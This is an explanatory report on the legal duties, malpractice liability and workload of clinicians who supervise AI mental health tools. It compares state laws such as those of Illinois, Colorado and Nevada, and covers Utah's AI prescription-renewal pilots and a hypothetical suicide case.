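# Liability, Workload and Staffing Accountability for Clinicians Who Supervise AI Mental Health Tools

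## What supervising an AI mental health tool involves

An AI mental health tool is software that talks with patients about their mental health, assesses them, or recommends or renews treatment. Many of these tools have a supervising clinician, a licensed professional such as a psychiatrist, psychologist, nurse practitioner, social worker or counselor who is responsible for overseeing the software's work with patients. The operator is the company, clinic or health system that offers the tool and decides how many clinicians oversee it.

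The word "supervision" comes from clinical training, where an experienced therapist oversees a trainee who sees a few patients a day. A chatbot can talk with thousands of people at once, and arrangements differ greatly in how much of this work the supervising clinician sees and what the clinician can do about it.

### What the tools do

The simplest tools help with paperwork. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), a guidance letter, describes software that transcribes therapy sessions and drafts summaries, which the therapist should check before they go into the patient's record. An inaccurate transcript can contribute to a wrong diagnosis, and a court may later treat it as an accurate record.

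Screening tools estimate the risk that a patient will harm themselves or someone else, or propose a diagnosis, using medical records, therapy notes and sometimes (with consent) social media. Irony, idiom and cultural context can mislead these tools, and the guidance warns that a therapist may trust a tool's estimate over their own knowledge of the patient. Intake bots collect a patient's history before the first appointment.

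Other tools talk with patients between sessions. A therapist might assign a bot that leads cognitive behavioral therapy exercises or holds extra talk-therapy sessions. The Utah guidance covers these bots only when the patient has an ongoing relationship with a licensed therapist who recommended or prescribed them.

Stand-alone chatbots have no such therapist. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry and law journal, distinguishes two kinds of chatbot. Mental health professionals helped design Wysa and the now-closed Woebot, and the makers labeled them as additions to professional care. General chatbots such as ChatGPT have far more users, and no licensed professional oversees what they tell people in distress. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) explains that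 American law also separates software by its intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strictly regulates software intended to diagnose or treat mental illness, while the Federal Trade Commission lightly regulates "well-being" software as a consumer product. In practice, the two categories of software have overlapping benefits and risks.

The newest use is renewing psychiatric medication. In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic start a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* lists psychiatric drugs among those covered. A second pilot, from the virtual psychiatric clinic Legion Health, would cover only psychiatric drugs. It had not begun by December 2, 2026, when *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported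 that Legion planned to launch by the end of the year. Legion's AI may renew only existing prescriptions, at the same dose, for stable patients. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics.

### Five positions a clinician can hold

| Position | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can change | What the clinician signs for |
|---|---|---|---|
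| Approving each output before release | The proposed message, note or renewal, with the file behind it | The output itself, before it reaches the patient | Each decision |
| Watching live | The conversation as it happens | The rest of the conversation, by stepping in or ending it | The sessions watched |
| Reading samples afterwards | Some or all finished conversations | Follow-up care and the tool's later behavior, but nothing the patient has already read | The review and its findings |
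| Answering flags | Only cases that an automatic alert or a request brings up | The patient's care from that point on | The response to each flag |
| Serving as clinical director | Policies and summary statistics, no individual cases | The rules the tool runs under, if the operator agrees | The program as a whole |

The Legion agreement moves its clinicians through several of these positions. For the first 250 requests, a licensed physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy (review before release). The rate of agreement between physicians and the AI must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians then check the next 1,000 requests after the fact (review after release), and the agreement rate must exceed 99%. After that, they read only random monthly samples. Doctronic's pilot is similar. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm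 Dinsmore, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%.

Doctronic's first five months give some idea of what approving every output involves. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. If Legion's threshold counts agreement the same way, a system that stayed at 91% would not pass the first stage.

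Alongside the other checks, Legion's AI must flag a patient and hand them to a human if it detects suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks. The speed of this handover, called escalation, depends on how quickly the human responds. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a provider's queue within "24 business hours", which could mean three eight-hour working days.

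Watching conversations live is the form of supervision closest to observing a trainee. It is also the hardest to scale, because the clinician must spend as long on each conversation as it lasts. At the other extreme, a clinical director may sign off on thousands of conversations without reading any of them. The director works instead on the list of excluded patients, the crisis protocol and the rules for escalation. One clinician can hold two of these positions at once, and which ones a clinician holds is rarely clear from their job title.

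### The parties, and three kinds of license holder

The developer, the licensing board and the insurer also matter, besides the patient, the supervising clinician and the operator. The developer builds the AI. It may also be the operator, as Legion is, or it may sell the tool to a clinic. The licensing board sets and enforces standards for a profession and can discipline its members. "Insurer" can mean the health insurer that pays for the patient's care or the malpractice insurer that covers claims against the clinician.

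These parties do not always work together. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it. In April 2026 the board asked for a suspension, arguing that renewing a prescription requires fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and drug interactions. State officials declined. The board oversees the state's physicians, but it had no veto over a system whose recommendations physicians were approving.

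"License holder" is just as ambiguous. It usually means a person with a professional license, who can lose the right to practice. It can also mean an organization with a facility license, such as a hospital or clinic. Some bills would add another kind, a company licensed to run a chatbot. The difference matters a lot when there are too few staff, because the person whose license is at risk may have no say in how many colleagues the operator hires.

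### When supervision is nominal

Supervision is nominal when the clinician lacks the time, the information or the authority to change what happens.

Time is the easiest to picture. A clinician with two free hours and 400 flagged conversations has 18 seconds for each.

A supervisor needs enough information to notice what the AI missed. Doctronic's reviewers judged each prescription renewal on what the AI had gathered. They could see when a lab result was missing, and sometimes asked for one, but a symptom the AI never asked about would have been much harder to notice. A clinician who reads only AI-written summaries of therapy conversations has a worse version of this problem.

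Authority means the power to stop or alter something, such as by blocking a message, calling a patient, pausing the tool or closing it to new users. The physicians who approve Legion's first 250 renewals will have this power over each prescription, because none goes to the pharmacy without their approval. A reviewer who can only mark a reply as "unsafe" in a spreadsheet does not have this authority.

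Under the Utah guidance, therapists should review AI-generated text thoroughly and monitor patients' conversations with bots, more often where the risk is higher. Therapists in private practice can often do this, because they chose the tool and know the patient. It is much less certain that an employee who joins a company's existing system can.

### Why operators want a clinician, and why clinicians are scarce

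One reason clinicians supervise AI tools is that the law may not allow the tools to operate alone. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene. Elsewhere, a tool that does a licensed professional's work generally needs a licensed professional to supervise it.

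Safety is another reason to involve a clinician, since someone has to take over when a patient is in danger. A clinician's involvement can also make a product billable, because American health insurers mostly pay for the services of licensed professionals. Where patients pay directly, the price has to cover the clinician's time. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal, which covers very little of a physician's time.

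*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that more Americans say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. But in a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy organization, 62% of people who had used AI for mental health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of those who had not.

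Use is widespread and growing. KFF found that 16% of American adults had turned to AI for mental health advice in the past year, including 28% of those under 30. The share was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among the insured. Figures for young people are higher:

- Among people aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had used chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received professional counseling. Of the chatbot users, 63% had told no one.
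- Among people aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once and 27% had done so in the past month, as HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reported.

The surveys worded their questions differently, so their figures cannot be read as a single trend. They mostly cover general chatbots, and much of this use therefore involves no clinician. Only 42% of KFF respondents who used AI for mental health said they later followed up with a professional. Operators that pay for real supervision compete with free, unsupervised products.

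Professionals are adopting AI more slowly. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) describes an early 2026 survey of more than 2,000 psychiatrists, in which 26% used AI for clinical notes and 16% for administrative tasks. The press release states that most psychiatrists do not use AI in their practice today, but the association's infographic on the same survey (American Psychiatric Association, 2026) gives the share who have not used it as 40%. Some may have tried it and stopped. Meanwhile, 77% of psychologists in a separate survey, described in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, said that their patients use AI.

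The shortage of clinicians that makes these tools attractive also makes supervisors hard to find. Most Utah counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, and the state estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care. Training a psychiatrist takes many years, so the number of psychiatrists cannot grow quickly to meet demand, and reviewing transcripts takes clinicians away from patients. Clinicians who also understand AI are even rarer. In the psychiatrists' survey, 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

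### Must a human always be involved?

If supervisors are this scarce, it matters whether every tool needs one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025) asked a group of experts this question and printed their answers separately because the Academy saw no consensus.

In the Academy's background note, the oversight a chatbot needs depends on what it is for. If it is therapy, the human in the loop is a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors its effect and handles any harm. Without a clinician, the same chatbot would resemble an over-the-counter drug, and regulators would check the claims made for it. If it is more of a companion, it might need much less oversight, though worries about children and people with severe illness would remain.

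In *AI and Mental Health Care*, Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist at Harvard, gives the firmest answer, which is that a human must always be in the loop. He argues that no one has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias, so human experts outside the system have to assess the outcomes. This is a good argument for outside evaluation but a weaker one for requiring a clinician to follow each patient, since independent auditors could assess outcomes without reading conversations as they happen.

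Nicholas Jacobson, who led the first clinical trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, says AI mental health tools need human oversight for now. Jacobson would tie the amount of oversight to the evidence of safety and effectiveness, and holds that no generative AI is ready to treat diagnosed conditions alone. The Therabot trial had human monitoring. Jacobson's judgment carries some weight because Jacobson builds these systems and names cost as the main drawback of supervising them.

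Hank Greely, who studies the law and ethics of new biomedical technologies, thinks human involvement should be required until those promoting AI prove that it does at least as well without a human. But he accepts that some tools might work better without a clinician interfering, and thinks AI should be compared with human care as it is, including its flaws. In his view, people must still make the final decisions about whether and how to use AI.

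Daniel Barron, a physician at Harvard Medical School, would set the level of human oversight task by task. Software could book appointments or give standard advice on sleep, while a definitive diagnosis would need substantial human oversight. Barron also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can undermine even a reviewer who is present and well qualified. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot, addresses the level of oversight less directly and asks for documented protocols for crises such as self-harm, along with monitoring after release.

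Robert Levenson, a psychologist who studies emotion, wants researchers to test the assumption by comparing how often disasters occur with AI and with human therapists. Humans tire and lose concentration, and some disasters will happen under either arrangement. Levenson also suggests that if software proves reliable at spotting suicide risk in recorded sessions, patients may come to want a bot checking their human therapist.

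Most of this disagreement is about evidence, and better trials could narrow it. The contributors also have different roles in mind for the human. Kleinman's is an outside expert, Barron's is a diagnostician and Greely's is the final decision-maker. Any of them could satisfy a law that requires only "a human in the loop".

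## Checking what the law lets a clinician hand over to AI

State laws on AI in therapy are more specific than "a human in the loop", but they differ from state to state. A therapist in Nevada can face professional discipline for using a therapy chatbot that is legal in Utah. A 2026 comparison in the National Law Review covers nine states with relevant laws: California, Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. A clinician can follow six steps to work out which rules apply.

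1. Find out where the patient is. Licensing rules generally follow the patient's location, so a clinician in Utah who treats someone in Nevada by video works under Nevada's rules.
2. Check whether that state's law covers the clinician's profession.
3. List what the AI does, such as drafting notes, proposing treatment or talking with the patient. One product often does several of these things, and the law may treat each differently.
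4. Look up whether the state keeps each function from AI or allows it with a professional's review.
5. Get any consent that the state requires.
6. Find out who enforces the law, and whether they can act against the clinician, the company or both.

### Seven "bans" that forbid different things

News coverage is a poor guide to these laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) also gives a total of seven, by adding five new laws to the earlier ones in Illinois and Nevada.

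Nevada forbids companies to offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont instead require that a qualified professional provide any therapy offered to the public. Tennessee only forbids presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional. Colorado also forbids companies to present AI as a therapist, but it lets them offer mental health chatbots. It mainly restricts therapists, and from January 2027 it will also stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy.

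| State | In force | Whom the law binds | What AI may not do | What AI may do if a professional reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Mental health professionals, including psychiatrists; AI companies | Anything in direct care | Draft session notes and billing records |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapists and psychiatric nurses, but not physicians; companies offering therapy | Hold therapeutic conversations, make independent decisions, detect emotions or mental states | Draft treatment plans and recommendations |
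| Colorado | August 2026 | Anyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy; companies' advertising | Hold therapeutic conversations unless the clinician takes part live | Draft treatment plans and recommendations |
| Maine | July 2026 | Licensed therapy professionals; companies offering therapy | Make independent clinical decisions | Draft treatment plans and recommendations |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Licensed professionals; companies offering therapy | Hold therapeutic conversations, make independent decisions, determine treatment plans, detect emotions | Document visits |
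| Vermont | June 2026 | Anyone who provides mental health services, including physicians; companies | Provide services that no professional has approved | Assist with any mental health service |
| California (AB 1979) | January 2027 | Health facilities, clinics and practices | Perform licensed clinical functions independently | Inform a clinician's judgment |
| Utah | May 2025 | Chatbot suppliers | Pass as human | No review required |
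| Tennessee | Signed April 2026 | Those who offer AI systems | Pose as a qualified professional | No review required |

### Whether the law covers the clinician

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* restricts how a "licensed professional" may use AI. The term covers psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, addiction counselors, music therapists, psychiatric nurses, and any other professional whom the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Psychiatrists are physicians, so these restrictions do not apply to them.

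The act gives no reason for leaving physicians out. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) points out that a psychologist and a psychiatrist may see the same patient, yet only the psychologist faces greater liability for using an AI tool in treatment. A pending New York bill has the same gap.

Despite the exclusion, Illinois psychiatrists still face limits on using AI for therapy. A separate clause forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a "licensed professional" conducts it. Since that term leaves out physicians, a literal reading would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant that, but a psychiatrist who gave patients a therapy chatbot would still struggle to show that a licensed professional had conducted the therapy.

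The Illinois definition also requires a license "issued by this State", which psychologists who treat Illinois patients under PSYPACT may not have. PSYPACT is an agreement among states that lets psychologists treat patients across state lines. According to Aldhalimi, it is in effect in 43 jurisdictions, including Illinois and Nevada. The act does not explain how it applies to psychologists who see Illinois patients this way.

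Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) avoids the gap for psychiatrists by naming them alongside psychologists, clinical social workers, counselors, psychiatric nurses and people training for these professions. It does not list family doctors who prescribe antidepressants. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) has the broadest definition, covering physicians, peer support providers, unlicensed psychotherapists and "any other professional who provides mental health services". The bill introduced by Maine state representative Amy Kuhn covered six types of provider.

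Colorado's law is less clear about psychiatrists. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) applies to licensed therapists and to any "other individual lawfully permitted" to provide psychotherapy, which appears to include psychiatrists. But the clause that makes a violation grounds for discipline covers only people licensed, registered or certified under the state's article on psychologists, social workers, counselors and similar professions. The General Assembly's own summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), states more broadly that "the appropriate licensing board" may discipline any regulated professional. Courts apply the act rather than the summary, so a psychiatrist in Colorado probably has the same duties as a psychologist but may not face the same discipline under this act.

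California's AB 1979 instead puts the duty on the workplace. It applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). These clinical rules don't cover a company that sells an app directly to consumers and is not a clinic, but the act does extend California's medical privacy law to companies that market health care chatbots.

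### Functions closed to AI and functions open with review

Some provisions bar AI from a function even if a clinician checks the result, while others allow the same function once a professional has reviewed and approved it. Nevada mostly takes the first approach. A provider there may not use AI "in connection with" care given directly to a patient, except for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and organizing session notes. Vermont lets professionals use any AI tool that meets federal health privacy rules if they review and approve the mental health services involved. Illinois bars AI from some functions and allows others with professional review and approval.

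Note-taking raises the fewest legal problems. Nevada, Illinois and Colorado let clinicians use AI to prepare or organize records, but make them responsible for checking the results. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) describes a similar duty in Rhode Island, where providers must tell patients when AI documents a visit and must review the record for accuracy.

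States differ more on treatment plans. Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Vermont let AI propose a plan if the professional reviews and approves it, while Nevada does not. Rhode Island's rule is less clear because two sources word it differently. Orrick's *Rhode Island*, a page in a law firm's guide to state AI laws, describes a ban on letting AI "generate" treatment plans, with no exception for approved ones. The National Law Review quotes the law as forbidding therapists to use AI to "determine" them. A therapist who rewrites an AI's draft has let AI generate a plan but has arguably determined it personally, which the second wording may allow. Rhode Island therapists would be safer writing their own plans until a regulator clarifies the rule.

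The rules for AI that talks with patients are stricter. Illinois and Rhode Island bar AI from any therapeutic communication with a client, and in Illinois this includes offering "reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. Colorado allows AI to communicate this way only when the clinician takes part in real time. Vermont lets a professional use a chatbot if they review and approve the service. Utah permits mental health chatbots to operate without a clinician if they disclose that they are AI.

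Colorado's act exempts therapists who recommend self-help tools for homework, journaling, mood monitoring or safety planning, as long as the tool does not diagnose or treat a disorder and states clearly that it cannot replace clinical care. A therapist there could therefore recommend a bot that teaches breathing exercises, but the exemption would not cover recommending a bot to treat a patient's panic disorder, even if it taught much the same exercises. Illinois exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not claim to offer therapy.

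Risk detection may be the most awkward case, because Illinois forbids a licensed professional to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if the professional approves the output afterwards. On a plain reading, an alert for suicidal thinking detects a mental state. If so, an Illinois psychologist could not use a feature that Utah's agreement with Legion Health requires. Legislators probably wanted to stop software from reading patients' feelings in place of a therapist, but the text has no exception for safety alerts. Colorado has no such ban and expressly allows AI to collect mood ratings and intake questionnaires.

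AB 1979 also forbids clinics from using AI to direct, guide or supervise unlicensed staff in clinical functions that legally require a license. An operator therefore cannot get around the act by having AI tell an unlicensed coach what to say to a patient, even though a human would deliver the care.

### What counts as review

The laws of Illinois, Nevada, Colorado and Vermont, along with AB 1979, contain no general definition of adequate review and set no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or required number of clinicians. Legal summaries of the laws in Maine, Rhode Island, Utah and Tennessee mention no such rule either. An Illinois psychologist who approves an AI-drafted treatment plan after ten seconds has arguably reviewed and approved it. The Illinois act makes the psychologist fully responsible for the tool's output, which may matter a great deal after a patient is harmed, but it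 sets no minimum time for the review.

Colorado comes closest to having a staffing rule. Its act requires "synchronous" interaction for therapeutic conversations, meaning that the clinician and client both actively participate, and specifies that reviewing a conversation afterwards does not count. The act does not forbid a clinician from joining several conversations at once, but actively participating in more than one or two would be difficult. Colorado has no comparable rule for treatment plans, so a clinician could approve a long queue of them at the end of the day.

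Vermont requires approval but does not specify when, so a clinician might review a chatbot's messages before or after release. Review after release is much easier, but a clinician probably cannot meaningfully approve a service that the patient has already received. The act calls for a report from the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council by January 15, 2027, with recommendations for further laws, so the legislature may return to the question soon.

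Nevada gives slightly more detail about paperwork, requiring a provider to "independently review the accuracy" of AI-generated billing records and session notes. "Independently" suggests checking a note against something other than the AI's own summary. A therapist who was in the room can check it against memory, but a supervising clinician who was not there would need the recording or transcript and the time to go through it.

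AB 1979 requires clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgment when AI informs a patient's care. A clinic that punished therapists for overriding the software would very likely break this rule. A clinic that gave them 30 seconds per case might also break it, since judgment takes time, but the act does not mention workload and the rule is not yet in force. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that the California Nurses Association sponsored the bill and that the board, which licenses therapists, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on the day he vetoed SB 903, a stricter bill on AI in therapy.

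These laws are clearer about who must review the AI's output. In Illinois and Colorado, approval has to come from a professional the state allows to provide therapy. An operator cannot assign the review to unlicensed staff or a second AI.

### Consent and enforcement

Illinois requires a patient's written consent before a professional uses AI for clinical support, such as preparing therapy notes, in a session that is recorded or transcribed. The patient must be told in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the patient can withdraw consent later.

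Colorado has nearly the same rule for using AI to record or transcribe sessions, but also bars therapists from turning away a patient for refusing consent. Consent lasts until the purpose or manner of use materially changes. Colorado therapists must also give every new client written information about what the act forbids, whether or not they record anything. Maine and Rhode Island also require consent for recorded sessions. The Nevada and Vermont acts have no consent rule, though ordinary privacy and informed-consent law still applies.

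These rules assume that clinicians know which AI they are using. Aldhalimi notes that hospitals and clinics often build AI into their electronic health records, and that clinicians may not know which tools are there. A therapist cannot explain the purpose of software they have never heard of, but can still be penalized under the Illinois law. Clinicians can address this by getting a written list of AI functions from their employer before agreeing to supervise or use any AI tool.

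Enforcement also varies by state. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine a person or company up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. In Nevada, licensing boards discipline clinicians for unprofessional conduct, while the state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health can seek up to $15,000 per violation from a company. Vermont also treats a clinician's violation as unprofessional conduct, and lets both the attorney general and private parties sue companies under its consumer protection law. Tennessee allows private lawsuits as well, according to AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026).

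Under AB 1979, California's medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians. When a violation amounts to practicing without a license, the relevant board can seek a court order to stop it. Rhode Island's law specifies no penalty for breaking its AI rules, though Orrick considers an injunction or loss of a license likely. Licensing boards may struggle to judge technical questions because their members are often practicing clinicians and members of the public, and Aldhalimi expects inconsistent enforcement as a result.

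Older laws can apply to chatbots too. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked federal and state officials to investigate Character.AI and Meta over chatbots that posed as therapists, calling this unlicensed practice. Two months later the Texas attorney general began investigating both companies for marketing chatbots as mental health tools. These actions concern how chatbots are presented, and they offer little guidance to a clinician who openly supervises one.

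### Utah's defense for suppliers

Utah's HB 452 regulates the companies behind mental health chatbots and leaves clinicians' use of AI to ordinary professional rules. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, forbids the sale of identifiable health data and restricts advertising. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

The law also offers suppliers an affirmative defense, a set of facts they can prove to avoid liability. To use it, a supplier must write a policy for its chatbot, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot, how the supplier tests it for safety, and how it responds when a user may be in danger. The supplier must also keep records of how it built the chatbot.

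This gives companies only a weak reason to hire clinicians. As Aldhalimi observes, the law does not define meaningful clinical involvement, so a supplier can meet the requirement with very little of it. A psychologist who spent two afternoons reviewing sample conversations might be enough. A supplier that does not want the defense does not have to describe any clinical involvement at all. The psychologist is in an uncomfortable position because their name may help protect the company, but the law gives them no power to delay or change the product.

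The defense also concerns how a company builds and reviews the chatbot, so a company could qualify for it without any clinician reading a real user's conversations.

### The federal layer

Federal approval of an AI tool as a medical device does not determine whether a particular clinician may use it. On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats depression in adults. It then asked how the risks would change if the chatbot were available without a prescription, or if it served children.

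Committee members generally wanted clinicians to stay involved and patients to have a way to reach a human in a crisis. They were more cautious about products for unsupervised use. The committee only advises the FDA, and it did not produce a number of patients per clinician or a standard for review. At the time of the meeting, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health treatment. In July 2026, the agency chose participants for TEMPO, a pilot program for digital health devices used in some Medicare care. Under the program, the FDA can choose not to enforce certain requirements while companies collect data.

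States differ in how they treat FDA-authorized products. Vermont lets a professional prescribe or recommend them. Illinois makes no exception for them, so a psychologist there may not let even an authorized chatbot talk therapeutically with a client. Colorado exempts products that the FDA has authorized or has agreed not to regulate actively, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. That condition removes most of the exemption's value, because companies usually seek FDA authorization to claim that their product treats something.

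The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which opposed "cumbersome regulation" and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so a clinician has to keep following the state's rules unless a court or Congress overrides them.

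Aldhalimi reports that the order set the stage for a court challenge to Colorado's first general AI law, which the state is replacing with a weaker one. Product rules in Utah and Nevada could face similar challenges. Restrictions on licensed clinicians are probably safer, because states have long controlled who may practice a health profession and how. If the challenges succeeded, therapists would still be bound by limits on AI, while the companies that make it would have fewer.

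### One planning tool in three states

Suppose a psychologist and a psychiatrist work for a group practice and see patients by video in Illinois, Colorado and Nevada. Both are licensed in all three states. The practice buys a tool that records and transcribes sessions, scores the patient's mood from their words and proposes a treatment plan. It does not talk with patients.

For an Illinois patient, the psychologist can probably use the planning function. The psychologist must review and approve each plan, tell the patient in writing what the AI is for, and get written consent. The psychologist must also turn off the mood score, because it detects an emotional state. Some doubt remains about the planning function because Illinois permits AI only for administrative and "supplementary" support and does not list treatment planning under either. But the law's ban on unapproved plans would make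 little sense if approved ones were also banned. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

The psychiatrist can use the whole tool with the same patient, including the mood score, without meeting those conditions, though other laws on recording, privacy and malpractice still apply. If the two clinicians share the patient, the psychologist should not assume they have the same freedom, because the act does not clearly address reading a mood score that a colleague's software produced.

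In Colorado, the psychologist can use all three functions if they have written consent to the recording, review the output and approve any treatment plan. The patient must also receive written information about the act's prohibitions at first contact. The psychiatrist should do the same, because the act appears to cover anyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy. It is unclear whether the medical board could treat a psychiatrist who skips these steps as violating the act.

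Nevada bars both clinicians from using the tool to plan treatment or score moods, even with the patient's consent and an hour of careful review. Their licensing board could discipline either of them for doing so. The practice could keep the part that organizes session notes if the clinician independently checks each note. It would need to switch off the other functions for every patient who is in Nevada during the session, including a Colorado patient who joins by video from a Las Vegas hotel.

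## Working out who is liable when a patient is harmed

A clinician can obey every state rule on AI and still face a malpractice suit, because a malpractice court decides whether someone's carelessness injured the patient. The licensing board decides whether the clinician used the tool lawfully.

Suppose a clinic buys a chatbot from a developer and offers it to patients between therapy sessions. A psychologist employed by the clinic supervises the chatbot and must answer every flag it raises and read a random 10% of each week's conversations. On Sunday night, a patient tells the chatbot that they have said goodbye to their family and won't need Thursday's appointment. The chatbot suggests a sleep exercise and raises no flag. The psychologist could open the transcript in the clinic's system but doesn't. On Tuesday, the patient attempts suicide and survives with permanent injuries.

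The patient could sue the psychologist, the clinic and the developer, and a lawyer would probably name all three. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, told Hollowell (2025), in *As AI Adoption Accelerates, Liability Becomes the Uneven Ground Beneath Providers’ Feet*, that it was unsettled how courts would divide malpractice liability among the clinician, the organization that deployed the AI and the developer. At that time no case had shown how courts would evaluate these tools, so most of the analysis has to draw on older law about doctors, trainees and drugs.

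### The claim against the psychologist

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient must generally show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it (breach) and so caused the injury (causation) (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Lawyers usually count the injury itself, or damage, as a fourth element.

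A psychologist clearly owes a duty to a patient already in therapy with them, but it is less clear whether they owe one to a patient they never met. American courts have dealt with similar situations in hospitals. In *Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hospital* (1992), an obstetrician was on call at home for doctors in training when a baby was injured at birth. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held that accepting the supervising role created a duty to supervise with reasonable care, even though the obstetrician had no prior relationship with the family. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a hospital doctor who advised a nurse practitioner by phone could owe a duty to a patient the doctor had never seen, because the doctor could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on the advice.

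By the same reasoning, a psychologist who agrees to read conversations and answer flags probably owes a duty to the people in them. The case for a duty is weaker for a clinical director who only approves policies. Operators sometimes write in their terms of use that the chatbot creates no treatment relationship. That claim would be hard to defend if the operator also advertised "supervision by licensed psychologists" or billed a health insurer under the psychologist's name.

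Breach depends on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same situation. In England, courts apply the Bolam test and consider whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way, according to Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*. Both standards are hard to apply to supervising a chatbot, because few psychologists have done it and there is no settled custom. A court would have to rely on expert witnesses, state laws, professional guidance and the clinic's own protocol.

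Either side could use the protocol in its argument. A psychologist who answered every flag and read the full 10% did what the clinic asked. The patient's expert might reply that no careful psychologist would accept a 10% sample for people with a history of suicide attempts. Courts can find a practice careless even if it is common. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most tugs had none. Courts have traditionally deferred more to custom in medicine, but Tacconelli and colleagues describe a shift towards asking what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available.

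The psychologist's best defense may be that the chatbot raised no flag. Mello told Hollowell that clinicians who follow a wrong answer from decision support are potentially liable unless they can show that relying on it was reasonable. That would be easier to show if the developer had supplied good test results for the alert, and harder if the psychologist knew that the alert caught only explicit statements such as "I want to die".

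The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, gives a comparable hypothetical in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). An AI misses a cancer on a chest x-ray, and a radiologist, reassured by the result, misses it too. The society thinks the radiologist and the developer should both be liable. Unlike the psychologist, who never opened the transcript, the radiologist did look at the x-ray.

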